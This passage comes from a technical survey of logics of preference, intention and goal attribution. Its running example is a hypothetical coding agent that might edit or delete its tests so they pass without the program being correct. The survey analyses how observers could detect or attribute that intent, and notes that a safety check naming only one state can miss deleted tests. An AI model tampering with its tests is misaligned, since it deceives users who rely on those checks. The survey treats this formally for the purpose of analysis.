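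| Pessimistic preference for p over q | the worst state where p is true is better than the worst where q is true |

The preference rows assume that p and q are each true in at least one state in the set. *Realistic* preferences use the same comparisons, but only among the most plausible states.

The definition of desire is unusual. An agent desires p if it finds every state where p is true at least somewhat attractive. Only the worst states have no attraction. For example, a coding agent might most prefer to repair the function (s1), then to edit the tests (s2), and then to do nothing (s3).

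| p | Des p | SDes p |
|---|---|---|
| *pass* | true | true |
| *correct* | true | true |
| *slow* | true | true |
| *pass* ∧ ¬*correct* | true | false |
| ¬*correct* | false | false |
| *pass* ∨ ¬*pass* | false | true |

In this logic, an agent that desires p also desires p ∧ q, for any q. In the fourth row, for example, the agent desires passing tests with an incorrect program only because it would like doing nothing even less. Strong desire avoids this result, but every agent strongly desires logical truths, because there are no states where they are false to compare with. Neither definition distinguishes *correct* from *slow*.

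Agents that rank outcomes the same way can still have different preferences. Tests count as honest here if *pass* ↔ *correct* is true, as it is at s1 and s3. An optimist with this ranking prefers honest tests, because s1 is better than s2. A pessimist prefers dishonest tests, because the worst honest outcome, s3, is worse than s2. If the pessimist considers doing nothing implausible, its *realistic* preference is for honest tests, since only s1 and s2 are then plausible. To attribute a preference, an observer therefore has to know how the agent ranks outcomes, whether it compares the best or the worst ones, and which ones it takes seriously.

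In the terms used so far, these are desires and preferences, not goals. Lorini adds choices in an extension of the logic but defines no operator for commitment.

### The crossroad game

In Lorini's main example, two autonomous vehicles meet at a crossroads. Each can stop or continue. A vehicle that stops loses time, and if both continue, they collide and both lose time. Each vehicle strongly desires not to lose time and strongly desires to avoid a collision. These desires largely determine vehicle 1's ranking, shown in the third column. The last column shows its ranking after a change of desire.

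| Choices of vehicles 1 and 2 | Who loses time | Vehicle 1's ranking | After radical revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| continue, stop | 2 | first | second |
| stop, continue | 1 | second or third | first |
| stop, stop | both | second or third | third |
| continue, continue | both, in a collision | last | last |

Vehicle 1 desires, but does not strongly desire, the outcome in which it gives way. Lorini says the same about the outcome in which vehicle 2 gives way, but this appears to be a slip. Vehicle 1 avoids losing time only in that outcome, so a strong desire not to lose time is also a strong desire for that outcome.

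Each vehicle's best response is to continue if the other stops and to stop if the other continues. Lorini proves that in such games, if all agents are rational and correctly believe what the others will choose, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. This game has two such equilibria, and each vehicle prefers a different one.

### Radical and conservative revision of desires

Vehicle 1 now learns that vehicle 2 is an ambulance, and comes to want the ambulance not to lose time. *Radical* desire revision with p places every state where p is true above every state where p is false, and otherwise keeps the old order. After the revision, vehicle 1's top-ranked outcome is the one in which the ambulance passes. Vehicle 1 still desires not to lose time itself, but no longer strongly.

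Both vehicles now rank the same equilibrium first, but their best responses have not changed. If the ambulance stops, it loses time whatever vehicle 1 does, so vehicle 1 still does better by continuing.

*Conservative* revision with p moves only the least desirable states where p is false to the bottom of the ranking. It changes nothing here because the worst outcome in which the ambulance loses time, the collision, is already at the bottom. Even before the news, Vehicle 1 counted as desiring that the ambulance lose no time, in the weak sense that it did not rank the ambulance's passage last.

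The coding agent can also revise its desires. A radical revision with *pass* ↔ *correct* changes its ranking from s1, s2, s3 to s1, s3, s2, so it would now rather do nothing than tamper with the tests. It no longer desires *pass*, because tampering, which is one way to make the tests pass, is now the worst outcome. By Lorini's definition, it now desires ¬*pass*, although it still ranks a correct program with passing tests first.

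Reduction axioms eliminate both kinds of revision. After a radical revision with p, one state is at least as desirable as another exactly when the following program leads to it in the old model:

(p? ; ≤D ; p?) ∪ (¬p? ; ≤D ; ¬p?) ∪ (¬p? ; ≡ ; p?)

The first two parts keep the old order among states that agree on p. The third links any state where p is false to any state in the information set where p is true. The language can build new relations out of old ones, so a statement about the revised ranking translates into a statement about the old one. A language with only ≤D could not express the change so directly.

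### Why intersection and complement call for names

The programs are also the reason the logic has names. By PDL's axiom for choice, ⟨π ∪ π′⟩p is equivalent to ⟨π⟩p ∨ ⟨π′⟩p. The corresponding equivalence for intersection, between ⟨π ∩ π′⟩p and ⟨π⟩p ∧ ⟨π′⟩p, is not valid.

Suppose the coding agent has revised its desires and ranks the outcomes s1, s3, s2, from most to least desirable. It ranks them s2, s3, s1, from most to least plausible. From s3, each of the two programs reaches a state that satisfies *pass*: s2 is at least as plausible as s3, and s1 is at least as desirable. But no state that satisfies *pass* is both at least as plausible and at least as desirable as s3.

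If we replace *pass* with a nominal, this cannot happen, because both programs have to reach the same state. The axiom

(⟨π⟩n ∧ ⟨π′⟩n) → ⟨π ∩ π′⟩n

is therefore valid. Names solve the problem of complement in the same way. If ≤D leads to the state named n, its complement does not. With an ordinary atom in place of n, that would be false, since each could lead to a different state where the atom is true.

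Areces and ten Cate trace this use of nominals to George Gargov, Solomon Passy and Tinko Tinchev, who worked in Sofia in the 1980s. They also qualify the claim that intersection needs names. In basic modal logic with several relations, the one-way principle ⟨π ∩ π′⟩p → (⟨π⟩p ∧ ⟨π′⟩p) is enough to prove every valid formula. But the principle also holds in models where the relation for π ∩ π′ is smaller than the true intersection, and formulas without names can't rule these models out. Names fix the relation exactly. Lorini says they make the logic easier to axiomatise, and conjectures that they also make it more expressive.

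To ensure that every state has a name, Lorini's proof system uses a rule with infinitely many premises: if, for every nominal n, a program cannot end at the state named n, then it cannot end anywhere. A proof that uses this rule can be infinitely long, so a computer can't simply write it out and check it.

### Names in a system that changes

In these examples, agents' attitudes have changed while the states have stayed the same. A user may also change the system, perhaps by locking the test files. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) adds nominals and satisfaction operators to ATL, the logic of group strategies, to form Hybrid ATL. In this logic, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(¬*crashed* U n) means that A can avoid a crash until it reaches the state named n. Unlike plain ATL, Hybrid ATL can also describe a state that no path from the present state reaches.

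Galimullin and colleagues then add operators that change the model. An update can set the truth value of an atom at a named state, redirect an action from one named state to another, or add a state with a new name. The language must therefore allow names that do not yet refer to any state, and @n p is false if n is such a name.

Locking the test files redirects *edit* from s2 to s3, so that trying to edit achieves nothing. (ATL requires every state to have actions, so we assume that actions at the outcome states change nothing.) The coding agent can reach n2 before the change but not afterwards, so a safety check that mentions only n2 would then find nothing wrong. But the agent can still delete the tests and reach s4. A check for *pass* ∧ ¬*correct* would reveal this, which makes describing the bad outcome safer here than naming a state.

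Names are more useful when descriptions stop being accurate. Suppose the user adds an independent check to the test suite, so that *pass* becomes false at s2. An agent that intends *pass* has to look for another outcome, while an agent that intends n2 can continue as before. Without the name, we could not say that the second agent still had the same goal. Hybrid ATL has no goal operator, so we would have to add one to express this contrast.

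Like announcements, changes to atoms at named states add no expressive power. Galimullin and colleagues translate them into Hybrid ATL, although the translation may be exponentially longer. Redirecting actions does add expressive power, which they show with an example of two agents who each choose between actions a and b. In one system the state changes if they choose the same action, and in the other it changes if they choose different actions. No formula of Hybrid ATL separates the systems, because in both the agents can change the state together and neither can control it alone. Suppose the outcome when both agents choose a at the starting state is redirected so that the state stays the same. In the first system, either agent can now keep the state unchanged by choosing a. In the second, the state already stayed the same when both chose a, so neither agent gains that power. Testing how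 systems respond to a change can therefore reveal a difference between them that their agents' present abilities do not.

The logic can also help find a suitable change. Deciding whether some update below a given size would make a formula true is NP-complete, so a proposed update is easy to check, but no known method finds one efficiently in every case.

### The cost of computing

Satisfiability and model checking are easy to confuse. Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether *some* model makes a formula true. A designer faces it when asking whether a specification is consistent or whether a principle holds for every possible agent. Model checking is the problem of deciding whether a formula is true in a given model, such as the test-suite model.

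For most of these logics, a simple procedure can check a formula against a finite model in polynomial time. It starts with the shortest parts of the formula and marks the states where each part is true. It represents each program as a list of pairs of states. Union, intersection and complement are easy to compute on these lists. The procedure computes sequence by joining pairs, and repetition by joining them until no new pairs appear.

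The binder requires more work, because the truth of a formula can depend on which states its variables name. With k variables and m states, there may be mᵏ combinations to try. This number is polynomial in m if k is fixed. If k can grow, the procedure may take exponential time, but it needs only polynomial memory because it can try the combinations one at a time.

The results in the middle column of the table are from Areces and ten Cate, and those in the last column follow from the procedure just described. EXPTIME-complete problems are the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest solvable with polynomial memory.

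| Logic | Satisfiability (Areces and ten Cate) | Checking one finite model |
|---|---|---|
| Basic modal logic | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
| Hybrid logic with nominals and @ | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time |
| Hybrid logic with nominals, @ and ↓ | undecidable | polynomial memory |
| PDL | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial time |
| PDL with nominals and the global modality | EXPTIME-complete | polynomial time |
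| The same with complement, and therefore intersection | highly undecidable | polynomial time |

A logic with complement and union of programs can also express intersection, because the intersection of two programs is the complement of the union of their complements. "Highly undecidable" means that no finite set of axioms and ordinary rules could produce a list of all the valid formulas. The undecidability result does not settle whether Lorini's logic is decidable, since that logic has no repetition and allows complements only of the two orderings. Lorini left the question open in 2021.

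The table shows no increase in complexity from adding nominals and satisfaction operators, but this depends on the other features of the logic. A single nominal raises the complexity of satisfiability from PSPACE to EXPTIME if the accessibility relation must be symmetric, and it does the same in a basic temporal logic with both past and future operators. Areces and ten Cate also describe a decidable logic that becomes undecidable when nominals are added.

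The binder ↓ makes satisfiability undecidable only in some cases. Satisfiability is decidable for formulas that never nest a □ inside a ↓ inside a □. It is also decidable over models with a single relation in which each state has at most a fixed number of successors.

To check whether a goal attribution is true in one finite model, a reader needs only the last column. If every state has a name, even the binder is unnecessary, since ↓x.p is equivalent to a finite list of conditions of the form "if this state is n0, then p with n0 in place of x". In the test-suite model, checking ↓x.I¬x at s0 means checking I¬n0 there.

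Checking a known change is also tractable, because model checking for ATL, Hybrid ATL and the extension with updates is P-complete and so solvable in polynomial time. It becomes harder if the formula is about strategies for changing the system. Catta, Galimullin and Mittelmann (2026), in *On Angels and Demons*, study a "demon" that removes arrows from a model and an "angel" that adds them, each with a budget for each step, while a traveller moves through the model. In one example, the demon is a security engineer cutting off a user's routes to an administrative module. Model checking is PSPACE-complete if only one of the two can act, and exponential memory is enough if both can.

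These figures measure complexity relative to the size of the model, which can itself be very large. In ATL, the transition table needs an entry for every state and every combination of the agents' actions, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents. The number of states can also be large. A coding project that depends on thirty independent true-or-false facts has more than a billion possible states. The logic of control and attempt avoids listing the states, but its model checking is PSPACE-complete.

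## Does an agent intend the side effects of what it intends?

Names for states and operators for change do not separate *correct* from *slow*, because the two atoms are true at the same state. The same difficulty arises in the dentist case, where a patient has a tooth filled knowing that it will hurt. He intends to have the tooth filled, but he does not seem to intend the pain. Cohen and Levesque presented their definition as one under which agents need not intend every side effect they foresee, and most later logics of intention have been designed to allow this too.

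The distinction can matter morally. In *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, Beddor and Goldstein describe a bomber who destroys a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will kill the civilians nearby and regretting it. A terrorist might drop the same bomb to kill them. According to the doctrine of double effect, there is an important moral difference between the two. Similarly, a user would want to know whether a coding agent repaired a function to make the program correct, accepting that it would run more slowly, or repaired it to slow the program down.

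### Which closure principles the logics accept

The four closure principles sort the earlier logics into three groups.

| Logic | Logical entailment | Necessary entailment | Logical equivalence | Necessary equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goal operator, Rao and Georgeff, Roy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cohen and Levesque's definition, as Meyer and colleagues simplify it | no | no | yes | yes |
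| KARO without selection | no | no | yes | yes |
| Jamroga and colleagues' goals, Broersen's attempts | no | no | yes | yes |
| KARO with selected goals | no | no | no | no |

The logics in the middle three rows reject the entailment principles because *pass* entails the logical truth *pass* ∨ ¬*pass*, and none of these logics counts a logical truth as a goal or an attempt. This reason has little to do with the dentist example. All three logics still accept necessary equivalence, so an agent that intends *correct* also intends *slow*.

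Rao and Georgeff nevertheless say that their logic handles the dentist case. They prove that an agent can intend to have a tooth filled, believe that pain inevitably accompanies a filling, and not intend the pain. This is consistent with the table because the agent's belief may be false somewhere in the model. Their proof relies on an intention tree outside every belief tree that contains a painless filling. The test-suite model has no similar tree because none of its correct programs is fast.

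### Means and side effects

Adding such a possibility is a poor solution even where one is available. Beddor and Goldstein explain why with the example of Carol, who intends to get drunk. She believes that she must buy alcohol first and that she will have a hangover afterwards. She would be irrational if she intended to get drunk without intending to buy alcohol, but she need not intend the hangover.

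Suppose that every state in Carol's goal set must be compatible with her beliefs, as in Cohen and Levesque's strong realism. She then buys alcohol in every one of those states, which is the right result, but she also has a hangover in every one. Now suppose that the goal set need only overlap with her beliefs, as in Sadek's weak realism. The set can then include a state where she drinks and feels fine the next day, so she doesn't intend the hangover. But it can also include a state where she drinks without having bought anything, so she may not intend to buy alcohol either.

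The coding agent has the same problem. Under weak realism, it could intend a correct program without intending a slow one only because its goal set included a fast, correct program that it had ruled out. If the goal set also included a state where somebody else had fixed the function, the agent could intend a correct program without intending to repair anything. In every state the agent believes possible, a correct program comes with both the repair and the slowness. The two kinds of realism constrain only how the goal set relates to the belief set, so they can't distinguish a means from a side effect.

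### Why a consequence may go unintended

Sometimes an agent doesn't intend a consequence of what it intends because it hasn't worked that consequence out. Beddor and Goldstein borrow the example of William III, who intended to avoid war with France but didn't intend to avoid *nuclear* war, because he had no concept of it. Khaitovich and Özgün note that someone may intend to keep to a vegan diet without intending to avoid cysteine, because they don't know what it is. Such ignorance also limits what people know and believe.

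In other cases, the agent sees the consequence but does not control it. The police intend to arrest whoever committed a murder, but they don't intend that there was a murder. Khaitovich and Özgün hold that an agent can intend only what it believes it controls. They also use this requirement to argue against closure under equivalence, and give two examples.

A patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment halves the risk. By agreeing to treatment, he intends to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth, but he doesn't intend to have a 50% chance of losing them. In another example, a citizen intends to pay her taxes to stay out of trouble. She knows that the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, so she pays her taxes exactly when they fund ceremonies, but she need not intend to fund them.

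In both examples, the agent knows that the two sentences are equivalent, so ignorance can't be the explanation. According to Khaitovich and Özgün, the patient controls whether the risk falls but not the risk that remains, and the citizen controls whether she pays but not what the monarch does with the money.

This explanation needs a strict notion of control. The citizen could prevent both the payment and the spending by refusing to pay, so if control only means that one's choice makes the difference, she controls both or neither. Khaitovich and Özgün point to a theory by the philosopher Mikayla Kelley, in which an agent controls an outcome only if its explanation centres on the agent's actions. The monarch's customs are part of the explanation of the ceremonies, so this theory may distinguish the two sentences.

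It is less helpful with the coding agent, whose repair makes the program both correct and slow. The agent knows that the program will be slow and could prevent this by waiting, so neither ignorance nor lack of control seems to explain why it might not intend *slow*. A better explanation is that the agent was deciding how to get a correct program, and speed played no part in that decision.

### Giving up part of the logic of conjunction

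One of the milder solutions changes the truth clause for preference. Neighbourhood semantics gives each agent a list of the sets of states it prefers, much as Semmling and Wansing's operator did for intentions. The patient's list can include the set of states where his tooth is filled without including the larger set where he is in pain. In *A Modal Logic for Beliefs and Pro Attitudes*, Su, Sattar and colleagues (2007) develop a logic of this kind with a complete set of axioms. They argue that its models can be derived from probabilistic programs with utilities, which would connect the agent's attitudes to something a computer can run.

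Meyer and colleagues report that the logic keeps preferences consistent with beliefs but lets an agent prefer p ∧ q without preferring each of p and q. A coding agent could therefore prefer that the tests pass and the program be correct without preferring that the tests pass. The inference from a conjunction to its conjuncts also fails for goals to achieve, but only where one conjunct is already true, and in this example both are still false. Neighbourhood semantics, like Semmling and Wansing's operator, can't separate *correct* from *slow*.

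### Limits on what the agent can think about

An awareness logic instead adds a list of sentences the agent is aware of. The agent intends p only if p is on that list and is true throughout its goal set. A related 1999 proposal by Xiaoping Chen and Guiquan Liu replaces complete states with descriptions that a limited mind could grasp. Each description is a consistent set of sentences built from finitely many atoms and may leave some questions open.

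Both approaches can avoid closure under logical equivalence, and both can handle the William III example. Khaitovich and Özgün object that neither approach explains how an agent can foresee something without intending it. The patient is well aware that the pain is coming, and the coding agent that its program will be slow, though neither intends it.

Khaitovich and Özgün make the same objection to the original KARO framework, because its list of selected wishes works like a list of sentences the agent is aware of. The objection seems less fair here, since a KARO agent can be fully aware of slowness and decline to select it. Khaitovich and Özgün also criticise van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge's theory of intention revision because its rules for practical reasoning are arbitrary, so a modeller could use them to block almost any inference, including agglomeration.

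### Decision problems as partitions

Beddor and Goldstein treat an intention as an answer to the question of what to do. Their model adds a decision problem D to the goal set. D divides a relevant region R of states into non-overlapping cells, one for each course of action the agent is considering. The agent intends p if and only if two conditions hold:

1. p is true at every state in the goal set.
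2. p is defined on D, meaning that the states in R where p is true make up one or more whole cells of D.

In the test-suite model, let R contain the outcomes s1, s2 and s3, and let the agent's goal set be {s1}. What the agent intends then depends on the question it is asking.

| Question | Cells | *pass* | *correct* | *slow* | *pass* ∧ *correct* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which action should I take? | {s1}, {s2}, {s3} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
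| Should I make the tests pass? | {s1, s2}, {s3} | yes | no | no | no |
| Should I make the program correct? | {s1}, {s2, s3} | no | yes | yes | yes |

In the third row, the agent intends *correct* without intending *pass*, although the program is correct only where the tests pass, so closure under necessary entailment fails. But the agent also intends *pass* ∧ *correct* without intending *pass*, the same result that made neighbourhood semantics unattractive. Beddor and Goldstein find it just as odd to say that Ana intends to ski at Zermatt and Chamonix but doesn't intend to ski at Chamonix.

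The second version avoids this by using a sentence's subject matter, or what the sentence is about. An atom's subject matter divides the states into cells, with the states where the atom is true in one and those where it is false in another. Negation leaves the subject matter unchanged. The sentences p ∧ q and p ∨ q have the same subject matter, whose cells are the non-empty overlaps between a cell of p's subject matter and a cell of q's. A sentence is now defined on D if every cell of its subject matter is made up of whole cells of D.

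The subject matter of *pass* ∧ *correct* has the cells {s1}, {s2} and {s3}. The decision problem in the third row doesn't separate s2 from s3, so the conjunction is no longer defined there and the agent doesn't intend it. More generally, an agent that intends a conjunction now intends both conjuncts.

Closure under logical equivalence also fails in this version. In the third row, the agent intends *correct* but not the equivalent sentence *correct* ∧ (*pass* ∨ ¬*pass*), which is partly about the tests. But in every row the agent still intends either both *correct* and *slow* or neither, because these atoms are true at the same states and so have the same subject matter.

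### Keeping the means and dropping the effects

To explain why Carol must intend to buy alcohol, Beddor and Goldstein require the goal set to lie within the belief set. They also require that if p is defined on a rational agent's decision problem, then so is anything the agent believes to be a necessary means to p. The result follows in three steps:

1. Carol intends to drink, so she drinks throughout her goal set, and drinking is defined on her decision problem.
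2. She believes that she can't drink without buying alcohol, so she also buys it throughout her goal set.
3. Because buying alcohol is a necessary means to drinking, it too is defined on her decision problem. She therefore intends it.

Carol's hangover need not be defined on her decision problem, because it is an effect of her drinking. Beddor and Goldstein defend treating effects differently from means on the grounds that deliberation takes effort. Thinking about whether to buy alcohol makes Carol more likely to succeed in drinking, but thinking about whether to have a hangover doesn't.

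This explains why a busy agent may leave side effects out of its deliberation, but some agents think about them. Beddor and Goldstein describe a "reflective carouser" who considers the hangover, hesitates, and drinks anyway. They suggest building her decision problem only from the acts she believes help to satisfy her desires, all things considered. These include buying and drinking, but not the hangover.

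The suggestion works only if the region R is wide enough. Suppose Carol is certain she will have a hangover if and only if she drinks, and R contains only states compatible with her beliefs. "Carol drinks" and "Carol has a hangover" are then true at the same states in R, so if one is defined on her decision problem, the other is too. Here too, separating them requires an extra possibility, so R must include one that Carol has ruled out, such as drinking without a hangover.

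The same thing happens with the coding agent. The filter keeps *correct* and removes *slow*, but *correct* divides the outcomes into {s1} and {s2, s3}. *Slow* is defined on that partition, so the agent still intends it. The filter's distinction between the two sentences is lost because the partition consists only of sets of states.

### Decision problems as topics

Khaitovich and Özgün give an example in which a partition is too coarse even though the agent considers every option separately. A railway clerk has 48 tickets, one for each hourly train from each of two platforms. A customer asks for train (2;13), which leaves platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk knows this but attends only to the train number, so he intends to sell a ticket for train (2;13) without intending to sell one for a train from platform 2. A partition with a cell for each train cannot represent this combination of intentions,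 because the trains from platform 2 make up 24 whole cells.

They therefore treat decision problems as basic objects, or topics, instead of dividing up the states. The model has a set of problems and an operation ⊕ that combines problems into larger ones. A problem d is part of e if d ⊕ e = e. A function sol gives each sentence the set of problems that it would at least partly solve. The modeller chooses sol for the atoms, subject to the rule that a sentence that helps to solve a problem also helps to solve any larger problem containing it. The rest follows:

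- sol(⊤) contains every problem.
- sol(¬p) = sol(p).
- sol(p ∨ q) contains the problems that are in both sol(p) and sol(q).
- sol(p ∧ q) contains every d ⊕ e with d in sol(p) and e in sol(q).

Finally, prob(s) is the problem that the agent is solving at s. The truth clause for intention is:

I p is true at s if and only if p is true at every state in G(s) and prob(s) is in sol(p).

Two problems and their combination are enough for the test-suite model. Let Q1 be the problem of whether the program works, Q2 the problem of how fast it runs, and Q1 ⊕ Q2 their combination. *Pass* and *correct* help to solve Q1, *slow* helps to solve Q2, and all three help to solve Q1 ⊕ Q2. The goal set at s0 is again {s1}.

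| Problem the agent is solving at s0 | I *pass* | I *correct* | I *slow* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 (whether the program works) | true | true | false |
| Q2 (how fast the program runs) | false | false | true |
| Q1 ⊕ Q2 | true | true | true |

Both agents repair the function and have the goal set {s1}. The first intends a correct program and merely foresees that it will be slow, while the second intends to slow the program down and merely foresees that it will be correct. The logic separates these two attributions without adding a fast correct program to the model.

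Khaitovich and Özgün use a similar model with a single state to show that all four closure principles fail, even for atoms. A weaker principle holds in their logic, by which an agent that intends p also intends q if q is true wherever p is true and q helps to solve the agent's decision problem. The first agent in the table therefore intends *pass* as well as *correct*. Intentions are also consistent, and an agent intends p ∧ q exactly when it intends p and intends q. They prove that their axioms are sound and strongly complete, so a conclusion is provable from a set of premises exactly when it is true wherever all the premises are true.

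Hyperintensional goal operators also appear in logics designed for artificial agents. In *Modeling C0 Family Logics for Artificial Intelligence*, Oswald, Rozek and Ferguson (2024) combine such operators for goals and obligations with an operator for belief at a time. The C0 logics are fragments of a larger family that artificial agents can use to reason about one another's minds. Logicians had defined that family only by its rules of proof. Oswald and colleagues give models for the C0 fragments and prove them all complete, but prove soundness only for those without time.

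### What topics add to awareness

The rules for sol imply that a sentence helps to solve a problem exactly when every atom in it does. An interpreter therefore needs only an agent's goal set and a list of the on-topic atoms to decide what the agent intends. Khaitovich and Özgün prove completeness with a model in which each decision problem is just a set of atoms, and they compare part of the construction to one used in awareness logics.

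The advance over awareness logic therefore lies mostly in interpretation. It is still an advance, because an agent can be aware of slowness when speed is not part of its problem. A list of atoms also guarantees that an agent that intends *pass* ∧ *correct* intends *correct* ∧ *pass*, which KARO's list of selected wishes does not.

Khaitovich and Özgün's logic still attributes some odd intentions. If *pass* is on topic, the agent intends that the tests either pass or do not pass, though no agent controls that. They use control to motivate their logic but leave formalizing control to future work. The logic also has no rule about means, so a coding agent could intend *correct* without intending to repair the function, if repairing were off topic. Beddor and Goldstein's requirement about necessary means would be a useful addition.

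The third row of the table raises the problem of the reflective carouser again. Suppose the coding agent thinks about speed, would prefer a fast program, and repairs the function anyway. Because sol(¬*slow*) is the same as sol(*slow*), an agent that cares about *avoiding* slowness has *slow* on topic and so counts as intending it. One could accept this result because the agent weighed the slowness and chose an option that includes it, but the patient who dreads the dentist's drill has also weighed the pain, and the logic was supposed to avoid counting that pain as intended.

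Combining the two accounts would avoid this result. Beddor and Goldstein's filter removes *slow* from the acts that serve the agent's desires, all things considered. If the remaining acts, rather than a partition, determine the topics, *slow* stays off topic and the agent intends only *correct*. The phrase "all things considered" is essential because avoiding slowness would satisfy one of the agent's desires, though its desire for a correct program outweighs that one.

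### How much should follow from an intention?

Both accounts keep agglomeration, which is open to dispute. Beddor and Goldstein discuss a counterexample that Goldstein proposed earlier. Ana intends to ski at each of fifteen resorts this winter, but she knows from experience that she plans too much and usually ends up exhausted and broke. She seems to intend to ski at each resort without intending to ski at all fifteen. Goldstein's earlier solution lets intention come in degrees, so Ana's intention to ski at each resort may be strong enough to count while her intention to ski at all of them is not. A coding agent with a long list of bugs and too little time is in a similar position.

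Beddor and Goldstein now count agglomeration as a virtue. They give the agent one decision problem covering all its options, because a rational agent has to fit its plans together. For example, what someone cooks tonight may limit what they can have for lunch tomorrow. They add that a defender of degrees could still use decision problems to handle side effects, so the two disputes are largely separate.

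Another worry is that too little follows from an intention. If Ana intends to buy a dog, it sounds strange to deny that she intends to buy a mammal. Beddor and Goldstein reply with a case in which she buys a beagle and learns that evening that biologists have reclassified dogs as birds. She is surprised but not disappointed, and it is not obvious that any of her intentions has failed. Anyone who disagrees can add the requirement that buying a mammal is on topic whenever buying a dog is.

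### Where the topics come from

In the test-suite model, only the functions sol and prob distinguish *correct* from *slow*, and the modeller supplies both. The logic can express the claim that the agent intended only a correct program, but it provides no evidence for that claim. Khaitovich and Özgün criticised an earlier theory for its arbitrary rules, and a freely chosen list of topics could be criticised for the same reason. Consistency and agglomeration hold for any list, but whether a side effect counts as intended depends on which topics the modeller includes.

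Intuition is an unreliable guide to topics. Beddor and Goldstein mention the Knobe effect, the finding that whether people judge a side effect to be intentional depends on whether it is morally good or bad. An observer who counts *slow* as on topic because the slowness did harm may be expressing blame instead of describing the agent's decision.

The user's instructions are a more objective source for the topic. If the user asked for a correct program and did not mention speed, it is natural to put *correct* on topic and leave *slow* off. But instructions show what the user wanted, and the agent may be solving a different problem.

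It is better to use the agent's own deliberation where the program makes it available. Some planning programs store the options they are comparing and the features on which they compare them. If running time is not among those features, *slow* is off topic. If it is, the interpreter also has to find out whether the program counts slowness for or against an option. (An observer may also be able to separate the two atoms with a causal test, by changing the situation so that correctness no longer brings slowness.)

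The beagle story suggests another source, which is what the agent would treat as failure. Many programs have a stopping condition. Suppose the coding agent stops once the program meets its specification and never measures running time. The agent would not resume work if its repair unexpectedly turned out fast, which is a good reason to leave *slow* off topic. But if the agent stops as soon as the tests pass and never checks the specification, the same reasoning puts only *pass* on topic. An agent that repaired the function would then intend neither a correct program nor a slow one.

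## Can goals be read off behaviour?

An observer can find out what a BDI program intends by reading its code, where the programmer wrote the intentions down. A system that learned its behaviour from data has no such record, as Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*. An observer may then have only the system's behaviour to go on. The logics determine what follows from a set of goals, but every example so far has started with the goals already given.

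### The intentional stance

On Dennett's view, successful prediction justifies attributing a goal. An observer who takes the physical stance predicts a system's behaviour from the laws that govern its parts. An observer who takes the intentional stance predicts that the system will do what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires should do. *Temporal Analysis of the Dynamics of Beliefs, Desires, and Intentions* (Jonker, Treur and de Vries, 2002) quotes Dennett's example of throwing a brick at someone. Anyone can predict that the person will duck, but nobody could do so by tracking particles from the brick to the eye and on through the nerves.

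Jonker and colleagues turn the stance into conditions on a record of behaviour. The record lists an agent's inputs (what it observes and what others tell it) and its outputs (its decisions to act, observe or communicate) over time. Grounding an attitude means finding a statement about this record that is true exactly when the agent has the attitude. The condition for believing p is that the agent has received the input that p and no contrary input since. So a coding agent that saw the tests fail an hour ago still believes they fail, even if someone has since fixed the function.

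Jonker and colleagues extended the approach to desires and intentions, and built an agent that uses it to identify another agent's attitudes. Finding the right statement may mean searching many histories, but checking it against a new history is quick. An agent could then foresee the circumstances in which another agent tends to form an unwelcome intention, and prevent those circumstances.

The approach assumes that two copies of an agent with the same inputs end up in the same internal state. That is reasonable for conventional software, but a language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so one copy of a coding agent might repair the function while another, with the same inputs, edits the tests. The observer would have to count the random numbers as inputs or make only probabilistic claims.

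### Counting the goals that fit

Suppose an observer knows the test-suite model and wants to find the agent's goal set. The candidates are the seven non-empty sets of outcomes. To link them to behaviour, the observer assumes that the agent takes an action leading into its goal set whenever one is available. (This is Roy's intention-rationality for a single agent, limited to goals within reach.) The observer first sees the agent repair the function when all three actions are available. Later, in the same situation but with the function locked, the agent edits the tests when it could have waited.

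| Goal set | After seeing *repair* | After also seeing *edit* chosen over *wait* |
|---|---|---|
| {s1} | possible | possible |
| {s2} | excluded | excluded |
| {s3} | excluded | excluded |
| {s1, s2} | possible | possible |
| {s1, s3} | possible | excluded |
| {s2, s3} | excluded | excluded |
| {s1, s2, s3} | possible | possible |

The first observation leaves the four goal sets that contain s1. The second excludes {s1, s3}, because an agent with that goal set would have waited, and leaves the other three.

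The goal set {s1} is still possible, even though editing doesn't lead to s1, because waiting doesn't lead there either. With the function locked, an agent that intends only s1 can't achieve its goal, and the assumption doesn't restrict what it does instead. A ranking of the other outcomes would help, but a goal set doesn't include one.

The count also depends on the agent's goal staying the same. An agent that started with {s1} might have found the function locked, dropped that goal as impossible, and adopted another. The edit would then be evidence only about the new goal.

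More observations like these can never exclude {s1, s2, s3}, because every action leads to a state in that set. Even after a thousand repairs, the agent might not care what happens. To exclude indifference, the observer must assume something about how an indifferent agent behaves. If an agent with goal set {s1, s2} chose between *repair* and *edit* by tossing a coin, the probability of ten repairs in a row would be 1 in 1,024. But if it always took the first suitable action on a list, and *repair* came first, ten repairs would be no evidence against {s1, s2}.

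Programs that learn to infer goals need similar assumptions. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system that infers an agent's desires, beliefs and destination from its path so far. The start of a path usually fits several explanations, so the system also uses the same agent's earlier paths. It can infer only goals from a fixed list, and its answers are well defined only if the agent behaves as though beliefs, desires and intentions guide it.

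### What if the outcome were certain anyway?

None of these observations can distinguish *correct* from *slow*, which are true at the same outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a causal test that can. An agent intends to cause an outcome by its action if another action would be just as good for it, were that action also certain to cause the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends to get the money but not to destroy the car.

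The full definition uses a causal model in which arrows link variables. One variable is the agent's decision, some are utilities (numbers the agent wants to be high), and the rest describe the world. Chance enters through background factors, and a *setting* fixes the values of all of them. A policy π determines the agent's decision from what it observes. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of a group of variables O, in a setting e, if three conditions hold:

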